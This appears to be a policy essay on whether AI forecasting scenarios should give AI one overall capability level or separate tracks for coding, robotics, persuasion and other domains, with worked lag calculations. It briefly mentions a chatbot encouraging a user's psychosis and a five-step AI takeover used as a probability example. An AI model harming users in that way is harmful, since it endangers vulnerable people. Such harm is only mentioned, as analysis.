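In the paper's Slow Burn scenario, where capability has the lowest score, skilled people are still better than AI at negotiating and building relationships. But hostile states use large numbers of agents to hold persuasive conversations with voters online, which erodes trust in elections. No single agent has to be as persuasive as a good campaigner if a state can run enough of them. An official who waited for AI to match people at every social skill would miss this danger.

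Morris and colleagues would still track the floor of general ability, because they expect dangerous spikes to become more likely as it rises. They argue that planning a serious attack usually requires a combination of reasoning, coding and knowledge of the field. If a model's floor is already high, improving one specialised skill may supply the last ability an attack needs. They also think a model whose floor is still "emerging" is less likely to cause major harm, even if it has substantial strengths.

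This reply is compatible with the UK advice, since a government can watch the floor without waiting for it to reach human level. Correlations between benchmark scores give the reply some support. But nobody has shown how far in advance a rising floor could be used to predict a particular spike, and narrow systems can produce spikes with hardly any floor. For example, measuring AlphaFold's general ability would have given no warning of its skill with proteins.

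## Why scenarios still use a single level

Most scenario sets still give AI one overall capability level, even though the order in which capabilities arrive affects who loses work first and which danger a government faces first. Some authors have good reasons for using a single level, while others take it from a forecasting question, chart or index built for another purpose.

### The number of combinations

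The Government Office for Science built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. It chose five uncertainties (capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics) and gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030, which makes 32 possible combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that made no sense. That left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

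Splitting capability into coding, science, persuasion, robotics and agency would have raised the number of axes from five to nine and the number of combinations from 32 to 512 (2⁹). If the same share had passed the checks, the experts would have had to choose from 208 combinations.

This is a good reason to publish few scenarios but a weaker reason to have only one capability axis, because the number of scenarios doesn't have to grow with the number of combinations. When the office updated its set in 2026, it separated labour displacement from adoption to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how AI affects jobs. The extra axis doubled the combinations of extremes to 64, and the office still published five scenarios. It didn't split capability, although that axis combines at least as many things.

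A small set of scenarios can also cover many pairings. Suppose a planner wants every pairing of extremes on two axes, such as strong coding with weak robotics, to appear in at least one scenario. Six scenarios are enough for up to ten axes. In the first scenario, every axis is low. Each axis is then high in exactly three of the other five, with a different three for each axis, and there are ten ways to choose three scenarios from five. Any two axes are both high in at least one scenario, because two sets of three chosen from five must overlap. Each is also high in at least one scenario where the other is low, because the two sets differ.

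If capability were split into five tracks, the 2026 set would have ten axes and 1,024 combinations of extremes. Six scenarios, one more than the office published, would be enough to cover every pair of extremes from different axes. Some of the six would probably make no sense as stories, and replacing them might take a few more scenarios. Even so, the number of combinations doesn't make a single capability level necessary.

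### One input, one threshold and one index

Research on scaling, which studies how AI improves as developers train it with more computing power, provides a better reason. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* counts computing power among the few forecasting inputs with real predictive value, because its growth follows from the economics of hardware and its effect on AI has been fairly regular. If one predictable input improves everything, a single pace parameter is a sensible summary. In symbols, with C for computing power,

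θ_d = a_d + b_d log C

Each domain d has its own starting point a_d and slope b_d, so this argument supports linked tracks with different shapes. It also works only where computing power limits progress. For example, a company with ten times as much computing power would still need examples of robots folding laundry.

Evidence that AI systems share a profile of strengths and weaknesses supports using a single level, as do correlated benchmark scores. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for each of several systems. The profiles had broadly the same shape and differed mainly in overall level. Language, social cognition and memory for facts were among the strongest abilities in almost every system. Object permanence (knowing that a thing still exists when it is out of sight) and planning actions were among the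 weakest. One level plus a fixed profile would describe these systems well. But the paper compares existing systems, so it can't show whether a new training method or a large investment in robots would change the profile's shape.

A worse reason for using a single level is that the term AGI refers to one threshold, which makes it easy to imagine a single quantity rising until it crosses a line. That line is much less definite than the question of when AGI will arrive implies. In a large expert survey cited in the same review, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of the 69-year difference arises because full automation also requires firms to deploy the machines, but framing the same definition differently can also shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. The review recommends following several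 imperfect indicators instead of looking for a definitive one.

Composite indices then provide a single line that rises over time. Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test because the index is meant to capture broad ability rather than specific skills. A single score is also easy to report. In November 2026, for example, Epoch AI announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. Anthropic used a version of the index in its safety-policy evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

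The people who produce these numbers are often more careful than those who reuse them. Ho and colleagues, who introduced the index, wrote that a single number can't fully describe AI capabilities and suggested building versions with several dimensions. Using METR's time-horizon line as the overall capability level goes against METR's own advice. METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and its human completion times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the job. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

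One rising line is also easier for readers to follow, which is a fair reason to put one on the first page. But readers still need to know what each level means. Epoch AI says that an index value is meaningless by itself, and it provides a chart that converts each value into expected scores on particular benchmarks. A hospital manager reading a scenario needs a similar conversion, from "level 3" to what AI could do on a ward, and adding it removes much of the simplicity.

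### When detail makes a story too convincing

Adding tracks has a cost that is easy to miss, because a more detailed story can seem likelier while becoming less probable. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman studied this conjunction effect in a 1983 paper. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

since every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. In July 1982, they put the rule to 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together.

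No forecaster contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. The invasion may also have reminded people of a route they had overlooked, which is one use of scenarios, and in that case 0.14% was too low. But 0.14% and 0.47% can't both be right, and a reader who sees only the detailed story has no warning of the inconsistency.

A plausible causal link strengthens the effect. In another of their experiments, 58% of respondents thought it more probable that a man had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a different man, so that it no longer helped to explain the heart attack, the figure fell to 29%. So a story in which better coding speeds up AI research, which then produces capable robots, is more likely to mislead readers than a table of scores for coding, research and robots. *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the same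 effect, warns about futurists who write long and plausible histories of the future.

The objection applies to single-level scenarios too. A capability score of 5 in the UK set stands for a list of claims about software, science, negotiation and robots. Using one number instead of separate tracks doesn't make the list any more probable, and readers can less easily see how much they are being asked to believe.

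Tversky and Kahneman also found that scenarios bias people towards outcomes that need a chain of likely steps, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. If an AI takeover needs five steps, each with an 87% chance given the ones before, its probability is 0.87⁵, or about 50%. If a serious AI-assisted attack could happen by any of ten independent routes, each with a 7% chance, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. The takeover makes a much better story, but an author who writes only about the most convincing chain will tend to neglect harms that can arise from several different capabilities.

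These problems don't rule out detailed scenarios. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but were a poor main tool for judging its probability. The UK scenarios don't include probabilities, so adding tracks would do little harm as long as officials don't treat the most vivid scenario as the most likely. The danger is greater in a survey or forecast that asks people how probable each bundle is.

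### Judging AI by its best or its worst

People who argue about AI progress often use a single level without having chosen one. Coey observes that some people judge AI by its best performance, see it rising continuously, and conclude that progress is fast. Others judge it by its worst performance and conclude that progress is slow, because they see every new model still making basic mistakes.

Imagine that an AI scores 90 for coding, 50 for contract law and 10 for housework, and a year later scores 99, 60 and 11. One camp judges the AI by its best score and sees a nine-point gain and near mastery, while the other judges it by its worst and sees a one-point gain and an AI that can barely start. Both accept the same scores but reduce them to different single levels. Coey finds that people's choice of standard is closely related to their overall view of AI, although a pessimist could in principle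 judge AI by its best performance and still expect little from it.

An AI system can reasonably be judged by its best or its worst performance, depending on the purpose. Its best performance matters most when one success is enough, as with a correct proof or a new material that a laboratory can test cheaply. When one failure can be terrible, as when a chatbot encourages a user's psychosis, the worst performance matters most. Both matter for a self-driving car, which should react faster than a person and also avoid mistakes that no person would make.

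A scenario author risks including the same future twice. A "fast" scenario that focuses on proofs and software and a "slow" one that focuses on unreliable assistants could describe the same year, judged by people with different standards. Before choosing two scenarios to represent different speeds, the author should check that the level of AI capability differs between them in at least one domain.

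### A test for when one level is enough

Whether to separate two domains depends on how long one lags behind the other, compared with how far apart in time the scenarios are. The lag is roughly

lag in years = gap between the domains ÷ yearly progress of the domain that is behind

If the lag between domains is much shorter than the number of years separating the scenarios, using a single level loses little information. If the lag is at least that long, the choice of domain matters at least as much as the choice of scenario. Some published scenarios are close together in time. In the UK set, AI can automate most of a remote worker's tasks "by 2030" in Augmented Growth and "from 2029 onwards" in Transformation Economy, a difference of about a year.

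In recent Claude models, for example, the lag in mathematics is negligible. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 have mathematics scores within 1 point of their general scores. The best general score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the lag is at most just under four weeks. The uncertainty in the scores is larger than the gap, but even a three-point gap would mean a lag of only 11 weeks, too short to change the plans of a ministry whose scenarios are a year apart.

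Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that its domain scores can't show whether AI as a whole is improving faster at mathematics than at other things, because they share the general index's overall pace.

For computer use in 2025, the lag changes the advice. On METR's rounded figures (software at 100 minutes, computer use at 2 minutes, both doubling every four months), computer use lagged software by 1.9 years. A hypothetical benefits agency employs programmers, as well as clerks who copy claims between old on-screen systems. In March 2025, it wants to know when AI will complete half of the eight-hour tasks in each job. Extending METR's rates gives the dates below, which are shown with a slower scenario set a year later.

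| Scenario | Programmers' tasks | Clerks' tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One level, fast | December 2025 | December 2025 |
| One level, a year later | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| Separate tracks, fast | December 2025 | November 2027 |

Even the slower single-level scenario is 11 months too early for the clerks. An agency that stopped recruiting them because of it could be short of staff for most of a year, even though AI was progressing as fast as the fast scenario assumed. With separate tracks, the advice would be to rethink programming jobs at once and keep hiring clerks. METR had few benchmarks for computer use and considered its estimate very uncertain, so the agency would need to recheck the gap every few months.

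The formula divides by the lagging domain's rate of progress, because that is the domain that has to catch up. If software is five times ahead of driving, for example, dividing by software's rate would give a lag of nine months instead of almost four years. A slowdown also lengthens the lag, so an author should calculate it at the pace of the slowest scenario.

Dividing a gap in points by the average rate of progress gives only a rough estimate of the lag in time. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best openly downloadable models were on average 8 points and four months behind the best closed ones, but dividing 8 points by the long-run average of 14 points a year gives nearly seven months. One likely reason is that the leading models were improving faster than that average. Where there is enough history, it is safer to look up when the leading model passed the trailing model's current level.

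There is no usable yearly rate of progress in persuasion to put into the formula, and barely one for household robots. In these domains, an author can only try a short lag and a long one and see whether the advice changes. Even a short lag can matter if the order in which capabilities arrive is important. If AI that finds security flaws arrived four months before AI that repairs them, attackers would have the advantage during those months.

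### Compromises between one level and many

The smallest change is to keep the single level and publish each domain's lag beside it, such as robots being five years behind software. The domains are still linked, so their order can't vary between scenarios, but readers can see that order and dispute it.

Adding a few variants, as the OECD did, lets the order change. The lag test can help authors choose them, since a variant is needed only where a plausible lag is long enough to alter somebody's decision. A set of five scenarios might therefore need two variants. The benefits agency would want one in which computer use lags, and a ministry planning for elderly care would want one in which robots arrive early.

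Scenario writers can also group the tracks. Coding, mathematics and scientific reasoning could form one group, since computers can check much of this work. Negotiation, persuasion and long-range judgement could form a second, and physical work a third. Combined with the UK's four other original axes, three groups give 128 combinations instead of 512, and two give 64. The second group is the least convincing, because developers can train a model to persuade without improving its judgement. A writer worried about elections should separate persuasion from the rest of that group.

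The UK set could include uneven progress without adding another scenario. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, so the office could give one of them capable robots and limit robots in the other to factories. This would remove a useful comparison between two futures with equal capability, but a department concerned with physical work might accept that.

A government can also plan around a single capability level while tracking progress in several domains. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends setting triggers in advance for reconsidering a plan, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks, or AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Because both examples concern the same group of abilities, a care ministry that relied on them could reconsider its plan while robots still can't help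 people out of bed, or get no warning when robots become able to. It therefore needs at least one trigger for physical work.
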